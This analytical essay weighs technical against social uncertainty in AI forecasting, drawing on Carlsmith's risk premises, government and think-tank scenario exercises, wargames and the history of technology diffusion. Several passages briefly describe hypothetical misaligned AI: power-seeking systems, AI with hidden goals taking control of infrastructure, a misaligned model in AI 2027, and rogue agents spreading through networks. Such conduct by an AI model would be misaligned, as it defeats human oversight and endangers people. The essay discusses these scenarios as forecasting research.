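In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Kind | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | Technical | 65% |
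| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | Social | 80% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | Technical | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | Mainly social | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Both | 40% |
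| That loss is an existential catastrophe | A value judgement | 95% |

The product is about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument put the overall probability of catastrophe at from far below 0.01% to more than 77%. A product can't be larger than its smallest factor, so anyone who reaches 77% by multiplying the probabilities of his premises must give every premise at least 77%. They would have to differ most from Carlsmith on whether alignment is hard and whether people fail to stop power-seeking AI, since he gave each 40%. The first question is technical, while the second depends on both how capable the AI is and how well people respond.

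The variance shares depend heavily on whether that premise about control counts as technical or social. The calculation assumes the premises are independent. If the premises about feasibility and alignment count as technical, and those about incentives, damage and loss of control count as social, technical questions account for about 15% of the variance in whether catastrophe happens, social questions for 21%, and their interaction for 64%. If loss of control counts as technical instead, the shares become 47%, 5% and 48%. The first split fits the view that governments could usually shut down a sufficiently capable AI if they acted promptly, and the second fits the view that such an AI would defeat any human response.

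Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while some concerned participants argued that avoiding one would require many things to go right. This disagreement affects the variance shares as much as any single probability does.

Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% thinks it requires both a technical failure and a social one, each with a probability of about 3.5%. Each factor alone accounts for about 3% of the variance, and their interaction for 93%. Now suppose a concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 20% thinks either failure alone would cause it, and gives each a probability of about 10.6%. Each factor then accounts for 47% of the variance, and their interaction for 6%.

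The two forecasters would also react differently to the same news. If the concerned forecaster learned that the technical problem was solved, their estimate of the risk would fall from 20% to 10.6%. If they learned that attempts to solve it had certainly failed, their estimate would rise to 100%. The sceptic, on learning of the same failure, would raise their estimate from 0.12% to 3.5% and still expect people to prevent the catastrophe.

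## What do scenario exercises treat as the main unknowns?

Government planners often write scenarios for AI's future instead of assigning probabilities to it. Karger and colleagues gave economists similar scenarios as conditions for their forecasts. Planners must first choose which unknowns will vary across the scenarios, and their choices show what experienced people think matters most. Six recent exercises give technical and social unknowns roughly equal space. This is weak evidence about which is larger, because planners choose unknowns that are useful to their readers and seldom say how likely each scenario is.

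### From a long list to a few futures

A scenario exercise usually starts with a long list of factors that could shape its subject. Experts rank them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. The factors that rank high on both become axes, and planners describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. Two axes give a grid of four futures. Each further axis doubles the number, so planners with many axes discard the combinations that make no sense and write stories about a handful of the others.

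The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the British government on scientific evidence, worked this way in 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five axes, which produce 32 combinations of extremes. The team tested each outcome against every other and eliminated the implausible combinations. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) gives each of the five a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every axis:

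| Axis | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Use | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of these futures have equally capable AI but very different levels of use. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where the models are unsafe but anyone can get them, use scores 2, the same as in the future where AI disappoints. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", where a few companies control safer systems, use scores 5.

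Ranking factors by importance and uncertainty resembles estimating variance shares, since only a factor that is both important and uncertain has a large share. But a variance share requires a stated outcome, such as growth in 2040, and GO-Science's experts were judging what mattered for the future of AI in general. The factors' scores in the five futures also don't show how uncertain each factor is. If the five futures were equally likely, the scores would have a variance of 3.8 for access, 2.2 for capability and only 0.6 for cooperation, but GO-Science still considered cooperation uncertain. It deliberately left out largely favourable futures so that policymakers would have problems to solve, which probably helps to explain why cooperation never scores above 3.

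### Technology first, then society

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced its first set of scenarios in June 2026. The team broadly kept its old axes but made labour displacement a separate one, because how widely people use AI and what it does to their jobs are different questions. It also moved limits such as shortages of computing power into the capability axis.

GO-Science grouped its five new scenarios by three paths of technical progress, then used the other unknowns to distinguish the scenarios within each path. In these scenarios, by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks if progress slows, matches most people at most tasks if it continues, and outperforms experts at nearly all tasks if it takes off.

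Slow Burn and Open Frontier both follow the slow path and score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems hold adoption at 1, and AI adds very little to growth. In Open Frontier, cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise adoption to about 3 and also give criminals better tools. On the middle path, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, firms replace a large share of their office workers.

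The fastest path has only one scenario, Take-Off, in which AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical infrastructure. If the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues are right to be least sure about growth under rapid progress, a second scenario would have been most useful here.

GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. As a result, none of the 2026 scenarios combines very capable AI with little use, although one of the 2023 scenarios did. GO-Science accepts that the combination is possible if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. It also thinks public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led governments to intervene. But it leaves all UK government policy out of the scenarios so that departments can use them to test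 their own plans. This is sensible for a planning tool, but it means the scenarios don't treat UK policy, which is part of society's response, as an unknown.

The GO-Science scenarios also cover a narrower range of technical progress than they appear to. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, so progress does not stop altogether in any of them.

### Which social unknowns drop out

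The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025. To choose them, the team began with 25 factors that could change important decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible and treated each as a yes-or-no question, for example whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

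CFG dropped public backlash, which it defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It reasoned that a backlash would matter mainly because it would make an international agreement or a halt to building larger models more likely. It dropped rapid uptake, defined as a billion weekly users, because uptake depends heavily on what AI can do, how safe it is and how developers compete. It left out large job losses for much the same reason.

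Dropping them avoids counting the same influence twice, but it also assumes an answer to a question that forecasters dispute. If uptake follows from the technology, society's response adds little uncertainty of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that premise, because they think diffusion is slow however good the methods are. A backlash could also have effects without producing CFG's agreement, which requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China. A ban by one country would not count, nor would companies deciding to keep AI away from customers.

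CFG then removed combinations it thought implausible or irrelevant. One rule excluded a US-China arms race in any world where AI hasn't automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would probably not make AI a security priority without that automation. This rule alone eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations, and it makes a political unknown depend on a technical one.

The team grouped what remained into about ten stories, which it later reworked into the five scenarios in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Each has two endings. Twenty experts commented on the drafts, and their comments changed Arms Race in particular. CFG had assumed that a state-backed race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so CFG wrote both endings.

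### Exercises with one or two axes

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had recently called for a six-month pause in leading AI development, ran a two-day workshop to look for policies that would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Its scenarios varied along two axes. The first combined takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with whether one developer or several would lead. The second was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete.

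These axes gave four possible worlds in 2030. Experts listed and ranked developments that would push events towards each one, and forecasters estimated probabilities for questions about the top twenty or so. For instance, they gave a 51% or 68% chance, depending on policy towards computer hardware, that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030. Metaculus warns against treating the results as authoritative, because only about 20 people took part and each question had five or six forecasters. The probabilities are for individual developments, not the four worlds.

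In one group's story, an event on one axis causes movement on the other. Terrorists use a language model to collect and fabricate blackmail material about politicians in five countries. The scandal leads governments to agree on a treaty that bans the largest training runs, which halts technical progress.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) sorts its scenarios by how fast AI advances and how well workers' skills keep up. In Supercharged Progress, breakthroughs come quickly, many workers are ready to use them, and productivity soars. A two-by-two grid gives both unknowns the same weight, whatever the planners believe about them, because half of the scenarios have fast progress and half have a well-prepared workforce.

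At the other extreme, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, varies only technical progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores AI in each case on nine abilities, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities by 2030 and 4 on the other two, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

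Hobbs and colleagues treat regulation, public opinion and adoption only as factors that could speed up or slow down technical progress, and they consider both the direction and the size of these effects uncertain. They interviewed nine experts chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. The experts expected performance in 2030 to fall within the two middle scenarios, although all of them considered a wide range plausible. In the stalled scenario, AI in 2030 still often makes mistakes and is limited to tasks that take people hours. Models were often completing day-long tasks by late 2026, so any plateau would now begin from a higher level.

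The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, uses the same four scenarios. It included them in collaboration with the OECD, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

### What the axes add up to

In the table below, an axis is technical if it concerns what AI systems can do, social if it concerns what people, firms or governments do, and mixed if it depends substantially on both.

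| Exercise | Technical | Mixed | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | Capability; safety | Ownership and access | Level of use; geopolitics |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Capability | Distribution and access; security; labour displacement | Adoption; global cooperation |
| CFG | Economically useful agents; automated AI research; a reliable alignment method | Guardrails against misuse; a narrow US lead over China; a clear front-runner; powerful open-weight models | US–China rivalry; an international safety agreement |
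| Metaculus | Takeoff speed | | Cooperation or competition |
| World Economic Forum | AI advancement | | Workforce skills |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Rate of progress | | |

Nine of the axes are technical, eight are mixed and eight are social. Counting the mixed axes as social gives 16 social axes to 9 technical, while counting them as technical gives 17 technical to 8 social. The balance therefore depends almost entirely on how one classifies questions such as who controls the best models.

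Five of the eight axes in the social column concern rivalry or cooperation, mainly between countries. Two concern how much people use AI, and one concerns workers' skills. No exercise gives domestic regulation or public backlash its own axis. Economists who call society the larger unknown usually mean adoption by firms, while scenario planners who include society mostly mean geopolitics, so support for one view is not support for the other.

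An exercise's purpose largely determined its axes. Governments can negotiate a treaty or change their export rules, but they can't decide whether larger models will keep improving. An exercise meant to compare policies, like the Metaculus workshop, will naturally include an axis that policy can change. Hobbs and colleagues wanted to tell governments how capable AI might become, so they needed only a technical axis. Neither choice of axes shows how much each unknown contributes to the spread of outcomes.

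GO-Science, CFG, and Hobbs and colleagues all declined to say how likely their scenarios are. CFG considered giving probabilities but decided that readers would do better to think through each future in detail. Without probabilities, the scenarios have no variance to divide, like the climate scientists' emissions paths. Giving them equal weights would be especially misleading, since planners include some futures because they would be hard to cope with. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing AI scenarios this way and compare it with defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack like those of 11 September 2001 even if they think another is improbable.

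### One path and two endings

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, follows a single sequence of events until late 2027, when a fictional company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems it can control. The technology is the same until that decision, so a human choice seems to be the decisive unknown in the story.

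But the company's choice accounts for all the variance in the scenario only because the scenario treats the events leading up to it as certain. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that events will reach such a decision, and a 50% chance that the company would then carry on. Under the formula for two conditions that must both hold, whether events get that far accounts for 41% of the variance in whether catastrophe follows, the company's choice for 18%, and their interaction for 41%.

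The scenario's writers were not certain. According to Sarma and colleagues, the writers' estimates had moved towards 2030 by early 2026. The writers have also changed other parts of the story. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it. This would presumably make it harder for the company to shut down its best system, so the number of close rivals could affect the choice that separated the original endings.

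The group's next publication focused on what people should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Its plan would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies and spread power among more companies and countries. The writers believe people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. In their view, human decisions could change when it arrives by many years, which *AI 2027* could not show because its endings diverge so late.

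### What players do when they can choose

In role-play exercises, players make the decisions that a scenario's writer would otherwise make. The longest-running one with published results is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments such as the US and China and companies such as OpenAI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes games of four to five hours, usually with four teams, in which the technology can develop in very different ways.

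*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. No team in any of these games delayed deploying an AI system because of safety concerns. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination between teams, but teams often broke the treaties they had signed.

A decision that goes the same way in every game adds no uncertainty, even if it does great harm. On this evidence, a forecaster should be fairly confident that competing developers won't hold back on their own, and much less confident about whether they will reach and keep an agreement. Even if the 43 games were a fair sample of how real leaders behave, seeing no delays would be consistent with a true rate of delay of up to about 7% per game. They were not a fair sample, since the players knew they were in a game and had only a few hours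 to build trust. The facilitators also warn that their own biases may have affected what they noticed and reported.

Dice often decided how a game ended. The teams' choices could still affect how much was at stake by then, but the range of endings partly reflects the odds the designers wrote into the rules. That range therefore doesn't measure how much of the real uncertainty comes from people and how much from the technology.

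*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that ran the same crisis scenario with different players. Each exercise in the series lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who in these runs played senior US officials advising the president. They first learned of a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer systems.

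The players' preferred responses varied widely depending on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted measures incompatible with those favoured by players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. Much of the apparent uncertainty about what a government would do was therefore uncertainty about who was responsible, which better tools for tracing the attack would have reduced. Many players also doubted that any response could work once the agents had spread so far. Smith and colleagues describe these patterns without counting how many players chose each option, so the share of the variation that came from the players themselves is unknown.

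Rich Girven reported in October 2025 that RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 hours of play. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion effort to build, within a year, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. An American company claims to have built it and asks Washington for help. In six runs of this scenario, players repeatedly wanted a credible way to check the company's claim. Girven stresses that the aim is to prepare officials for a crisis, not to predict one.

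Another set of exercises shows how a change in the technology can cancel the effect of a policy. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had some power over the model in the first turn, but lost it in the second, when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. The designers decided that the rival model would appear, so the sessions are not evidence of how likely governments are to lose control in this way.

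## How did earlier technologies spread, and where did forecasts of them fail?

Although we know how earlier technologies turned out, their history doesn't consistently show whether technical progress or society's response is the larger unknown. Forecasters could have predicted falling costs fairly well from past trends, while they have sometimes been badly wrong about how much of a technology people would want, pay for or accept. But when Japanese experts reviewed more than 4,000 old forecasts, they found that technical difficulty was the most common reason the failed ones had failed. The best data on how technologies spread leave out some that society rejected.

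### How long countries took to adopt

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. The technologies came from transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steelmaking and electricity. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

Records rarely show when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later use. In their model, use of a new technology grows steeply at first and then more slowly, and the bend in the curve shows how long ago the technology arrived. The 45 years are therefore the wait until a country starts using a technology, and widespread use comes later.

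The lags vary widely. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance, differences between countries for 18%, and the overlap between the two for 11%, with 17% unexplained. All of this variance is in how long people took to adopt technologies that already existed, so the split doesn't separate technical progress from society's response. It shows only that the technology is a better predictor of the lag than the country.

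Newer technologies spread faster, and this trend began long before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Standard deviation between countries (years) |
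|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 37 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 21 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 22 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 10 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 1 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 2 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 4 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 2 |

Across all 31 technologies, one invented a century after another took about two thirds less time to reach countries. Part of this drop exists only because the data end too soon to capture long lags. The 4G data stop in 2023, so no country can show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries 4G hasn't yet reached are left out. The personal computer's short lag is more convincing, because longer lags had decades to show up. The 4G figure also measures how many people live within reach of a network, which depends on phone companies more than on users.

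Early arrival doesn't guarantee heavy use. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use adopted technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap in intensity was wider for the newer ones, even though adoption lags shrank. Mobile networks were an exception, with developing economies using 4G more intensively than rich ones. A forecaster could therefore predict a technology's arrival date correctly and still be very wrong about how much it changes the economy.

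### Why factories were slow to benefit from electricity

The economist Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" gives the standard explanation for why electric power took decades to raise productivity in American factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand along the shafts. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, with frames strong enough to support the weight of the shafts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, an arrangement called group drive. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online explainer of David's paper, the switch changed little.

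The large gains from electricity came when engineers put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings, with machines placed in the order the work required. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity cut the energy needed to drive machinery, but that getting more output from the same capital and labour mattered more.

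Electric motors supplied about 3% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899. By 1930 they supplied 80% of factory power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025). David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the jump in manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, when firms adopted factories designed around electricity.

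David attributed the slow start of factory electrification largely to owners who saw no profit in scrapping steam-driven plants that still worked. Newport points out in *On the Dynamo and Email*, a summary of David's argument, that putting a small motor on each machine seems obvious only in hindsight. The delay was therefore partly about investment and partly about learning, neither of which required a change in public opinion or the law.

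A forecaster in 1900 who knew how long factory buildings lasted could have foreseen some of this delay and guessed that most of the buildings would still have shafts in 1910.

### How well cost trends predict later costs

Costs are the part of technical progress with the longest records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past costs predict later ones, using products as different as transistors, beer and solar panels. Their method extends a technology's average yearly change in cost into the future. It also treats each year's departure from the trend as a shock with a permanent effect, so that errors build up. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* the number of years ahead and *m* the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the variance of the forecast error (in logarithms of cost) is

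**K² (τ + τ²/m)**

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in estimating the trend. With five past changes and a forecast 20 years ahead, the terms are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the expected error comes from not knowing the true trend. With 33 past changes, the second term shrinks to about 12. Many AI trends have only a few years of data, so they resemble the case with five past changes.

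Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts as if from past dates, each using six years of cost data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Allowing for shocks that tend to continue in the same direction the next year closed the gap. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

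Forecasters can therefore know roughly how wrong they are likely to be, though the errors may still be large. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a median price of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18, roughly a 60-fold difference. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

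They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On their fitted line, a technology whose costs fall five times as fast has yearly shocks about four times as large. If AI follows the same pattern, its rapid progress makes its future costs harder to forecast than those of most products. Cost trends also can't be used to predict when a system will first be able to do something new, which is a large part of what AI forecasters disagree about.

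Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of the 66 technologies they had collected data on, because those 13 showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Dropping them made sense for a study of technologies that improve, but forecasters at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s, American officials expected nuclear reactors to supply much of the country's electricity by the end of the century. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, they forecast 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000 (one gigawatt is roughly one large reactor), but the actual figure was 98. They also expected capacity to grow by nearly 700 gigawatts in the 1990s, when it actually fell slightly. The Academy attributes the forecast to the Energy Information Administration, which was not created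 until 1977. The forecast more likely came from the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972).

Overestimated demand for electricity explains a substantial part of the error. The American power system had about 800 gigawatts of capacity from all sources in 2000. Even if every power station had been nuclear, the forecast would have been 400 gigawatts too high, more than a third of the 1,100-gigawatt shortfall. Utilities made the same mistake in their 1972 plans for new power stations of every kind, overestimating construction by 25% for the late 1970s and 60% for the early 1980s. The Academy blames the oil price shocks, which the energy models of the early 1970s did not predict.

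Forecasts of nuclear power in France were far too high even though the government stayed committed to it. Global Chance, a French association of energy experts, reports that a 1973 study forecast electricity demand of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, about 75% above the actual figure of about 430. Later official reports projected 158 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but France had about 63. The capacity forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5, and the error in demand could account for a factor of about 1.7.

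Cost probably explains much of the rest in the United States. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. As late as 1970, planners had complete cost figures for only five large reactors. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* argues that the country pushed the technology too quickly, and other writers blame safety rules that changed while plants were under construction. These explanations are hard to separate, because an immature design gives regulators good reasons to demand changes, which make it more expensive.

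Public opposition slowed nuclear power partly through licensing. In 1971, campaigners against a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the Atomic Energy Commission to carry out fuller environmental reviews, which added to delays. But licensing was not the only obstacle. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, regulators issued 13 operating licences within ten months in 1974, while lenders were offering harder terms and demand growth was in doubt. New orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 turned many more people against nuclear power. Opposition was therefore probably not the main cause of the early cancellations, though it may have prevented a later recovery.

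The evidence isn't enough to determine exactly how much cost, regulation, demand and opposition each contributed to the errors in nuclear forecasts. These factors also affected one another, since delays raised interest payments and expensive electricity reduced demand. But one of the largest errors was about how much electricity people would use, which is separate from both the reactors and society's response to them. An AI forecast could likewise be right about the systems and the laws but wrong about how much more software or advice people would want.

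### A crop Europe refused and a car that wasn't ready

Genetically modified crops come close to a test that is hard to run on AI, where the technology is the same and only society differs. American farmers began planting them widely in the mid-1990s, and modified varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soybean and cotton land. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Since then its farmers have grown essentially one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. A 2015 law let member states ban cultivation without showing that a crop was unsafe, and more than half of them introduced bans.

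The genetically modified seeds worked on both continents, so no one could have predicted the difference in adoption from field trials. One common explanation is that the mad cow disease crisis of 1996 had destroyed Europeans' trust in food regulators just before the first modified crops arrived. If that is right, the outcome depended on an unrelated scandal. But Europe refused only some uses of the technology, and it still imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

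Driverless cars had nearly the opposite problem. In 2011 Nevada passed a law allowing them, before any company had a car that could safely drive without supervision. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, predicted that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. The main obstacle was the huge number of rare situations on real roads that the cars had to handle before engineers could remove the driver.

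Society still affected how fast driverless cars spread. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road. The decision was political, but a technical failure prompted it. The public also influences how safe the cars must be, and one that tolerated more accidents would have had them sooner.

### Why old forecasts failed

Individual cases can support either side, so studies that score many forecasts are more helpful. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts did hardly better than anyone else.

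This is the most direct historical support for treating society as the larger unknown. But predictions about a technology's effects would tend to be less accurate than predictions about its spread even if society were fairly predictable, because the effects usually depend on the spread. A prediction that cars will empty the city centres usually fails if cars don't spread, and may fail even if they do.

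The most useful record comes from Japan, where the government has asked experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. They estimate when each of several hundred developments will happen, see the group's answers, and can then revise their own, a procedure called the Delphi method. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports how expert panels judged the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys. About 70% had come about at least in part. For the others, the panels recorded why not:

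| Topic | Year of survey | Expected by | Reason it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine against HIV | 1992 | 2003 | Technical difficulty |
| Disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 1992 | 2009 | Social problem |
| Standards for releasing genetically modified organisms, and their use to clean up the environment | 1992 | 2006 | Social problem |
| Mining of deep-sea minerals | 1992 | 2006 | Cost |
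| Worldwide connection through ISDN, a digital telephone network | 1992 | 2004 | Replaced by another technology |
| Programming computers by voice | 1977 | 1996 | Little need |

Technical problems were the most frequent reason for failure overall, and in medicine and health care they were a reason for more than 75% of the failures. Cost mattered most in fields such as energy, transport and space. Social problems and lack of need had a larger share in the first two surveys, where many topics involved social aspects. The share of technical problems grew from one survey to the next.

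The result therefore depends on what the surveys asked. Forecasts of laboratory goals will fail mainly for technical reasons, and the judges were technical experts, who may notice technical obstacles more readily than social ones. The early surveys had more social content, so they are a fairer comparison for AI forecasts about jobs or growth, and social causes accounted for a larger share of their failures.

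The 70% figure is also generous, because it counts topics that were only partly realised. In *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), a report by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), experts judged that 28% of the first survey's topics had been fully realised after about 20 years, and only 10% of the fifth's. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reassessed 1,596 topics, mostly from surveys in the 1990s, and again found that about 70% had been realised at least in part.

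Counting only failures leaves out the developments that came early. Experts in the 1992 survey expected 46 life-science developments to happen after 2010, but 29 had happened at least in part by the end of 2009. A later panel predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015, just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. The expected date for preventing the spread of cancer through the body, however, moved later with every survey. These large errors concerned the science and went in both directions.

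Forecasts about computing have a better record. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Judges rated fewer than half as good and timely forecasts, but about 80% of those in computing and communication were correct. Steadily falling costs probably helped. It isn't clear that AI shares this advantage, because the price of computing is much easier to extrapolate than the abilities of a model trained with it.

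### How fast AI has spread

By Comin and Hobijn's measure, AI has hardly any adoption lag in rich countries, because people could use ChatGPT through a web browser on the day OpenAI released it. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies, counting from the first mass-market product of each. Generative AI had reached 40% of American adults by August 2024, within two years, while the internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

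Figures from late 2026 show a similar contrast between trying AI and relying on it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey data showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

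The Census Bureau counts firms, most of which are small, while Gallup counts people, many of whom work for large employers or may use AI without a company policy on it. Together, the surveys suggest that AI reached workers faster than it changed firms, although even the 16% figure counts users rather than hours of work.

Programming is the best place to look for AI's effects on output, since adoption is high and AI is good at the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

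A rough calculation shows how both figures could be right. Suppose each release takes a fixed amount of work, and AI speeds up only the coding, by a factor of 2.8. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work. On the same assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. The 180% is the top of a range, and more coding activity may not mean more finished code, so coding's true share of the work could be quite different.

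This resembles a factory that has replaced its steam engine but kept its shafts. If firms reorganise testing and approval around AI, releases could rise much further. Or better AI could do more of the testing itself, which would mean the limit was technical. The downloads also suggest that people may not have wanted much more software, just as Americans in 2000 didn't want as much electricity as planners had expected to sell them.

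### How far the comparison holds

Most office work can adopt AI without new buildings or equipment, because employees already have computers and a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight. Electrification was delayed partly because each factory owner had to buy new motors and often a new building. The internet and mobile networks spread with short lags, which suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Firms still have to learn how to reorganise, as people who see AI as a normal technology emphasise, but a capable AI system might help them do it, which an electric motor could not. Physical work is closer to electrification, since robots must be built, installed and maintained.

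Estimates of the lag also depend on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although people were driving electric cars in the nineteenth century. For AI, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives almost no lag, while counting from the first AI programs of the 1950s gives about 70 years. Neither is wrong, but the first mostly measures how fast people take up a finished product, and the second includes decades in which the technology didn't work well enough to use.

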